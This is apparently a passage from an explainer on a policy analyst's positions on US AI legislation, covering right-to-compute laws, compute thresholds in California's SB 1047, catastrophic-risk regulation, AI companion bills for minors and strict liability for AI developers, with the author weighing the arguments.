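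The law doesn't excuse crimes. For example, a driver who follows Google Maps into a traffic violation still gets a ticket. The law shifts the burden of proof to the government, as permissionless innovation does. Some critics say the Constitution and property law already protect computing. Barkley and Chinault respond that legislatures often need to state an implied right once a new technology becomes a target for regulation, so that courts and agencies have a clear baseline.

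Montana's SB 212, signed in April 2025, was the first such act. Bills were pending in Ohio, South Carolina and New Hampshire when the explainer came out. New Hampshire's House had rejected an earlier constitutional amendment, and at the hearing on the newer bill, its sponsor used an AI tool to deliver spoken testimony.

The infrastructure exception usually consists of a risk-management policy and human oversight, and Barkley and Chinault cite Montana's law as an example. When Barkley praised the Montana bill in a March 2025 newspaper commentary, he described yearly testing of the policy and a reliable way to return a system to human control. Because the exception depends on where someone uses an AI system, it covers a model that runs a power station but not one that could help an outsider attack the station.

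Barkley and Chinault object most to rules that apply once a system passes a certain amount of computing power. Their example is SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, and would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan. Barkley and Chinault concede that the threshold would have caught only the largest developers, but they object to the precedent. Once the law treats computing power as a reason for regulation, they argue, a later legislature can lower the threshold until a family needs special approval for its home server.

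A home server with a very good graphics card performs about 10^14 operations a second, so it would need about 30,000 years to reach SB 1047's threshold. That threshold also counted the computing used to train a model, not to run one. The bill didn't require a licence, so "permission slip" overstates its requirements.

The explainer omits a practical argument for thresholds. A regulator who wants to examine powerful models before release needs to know which ones to examine. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, but its developer knows roughly how much computing the training will take, and more computing has generally produced more capable models. A high threshold also exempts universities and startups automatically. On this view, the threshold only determines who has to run the tests that show whether a model is dangerous.

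The slippery slope argument still has some merit. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed threshold misses more of the capable models each year, and a regulator who wants to keep up has to lower it. Newsom's reason for the veto was nearly the opposite of Barkley's. He thought a rule for only the largest and most expensive models could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

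### Catastrophic risk

Barkley doesn't appear to have published a view on catastrophic risk from AI, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills thousands, or on loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. He came closest in the March 2025 commentary, where he credited Montana's human-control rule with "mitigating the risks of unchecked autonomy" and wrote that government should limit freedom only for demonstrable harm to others, "not based on hypothetical risks".

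Taken literally, that principle rules out almost any law aimed at a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, and his opposition to SB 53 and the RAISE Act fits it. The principle doesn't make clear whether he thinks such catastrophes are very unlikely or thinks legislation is a poor way to prevent them. Evidence about what AI systems can do might persuade someone who thinks catastrophes are unlikely, but someone who doubts legislation would want to see a law that worked.

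### Children, chatbots and liability

Some of Barkley's federal work in 2026 has been about children, a return to his earlier subject of age verification. He had already discussed AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or partner, on a June 2025 panel with a New York assemblyman and a lawyer from the Tech Justice Law Project. In its announcement of the panel, *Should Policymakers Regulate Human-AI Relationships?* (2025), ITIF asked whether the law should require such products to keep healthy boundaries with vulnerable users.

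The GUARD Act, a Senate bill by the Republican Josh Hawley, would go further. It would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, and punish companies whose chatbots produce sexually explicit content for minors, according to Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*. Companies would have to freeze every account until its user proved their age. Reason thought the bill was the most likely of the pending AI bills to become law.

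In *False GUARD*, an opinion piece for the *Washington Examiner*, Barkley argued that the bill relies on outdated technology, violates constitutional rights and would leave children less prepared for an economy that demands AI skills. He wanted Congress to help parents use safer tools and companies build them. The case for the bill rests largely on deaths such as that of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who shot himself in 2024 after allegedly becoming obsessed with a companion chatbot. The argument about age checks answers that case, because adults would have to go through them too, but the argument about skills doesn't really, since a teenager can learn to use AI without a companion chatbot.

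He also opposed the AI LEAD Act, which would impose strict liability on developers of "unreasonably dangerous" AI, so that an injured person could win without proving carelessness. Reason quotes him as saying that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, exists because researchers were "free to release and iterate on imperfect models in the open", and that strict liability would have discouraged them. AlphaFold is an odd example, because scientists test its predictions in a laboratory long before a patient takes any resulting drug. A wrong prediction mostly wastes their time, and it's hard to see who would have sued. A small developer releasing a general-purpose chatbot, with no control over how people use it, would have been a better example.
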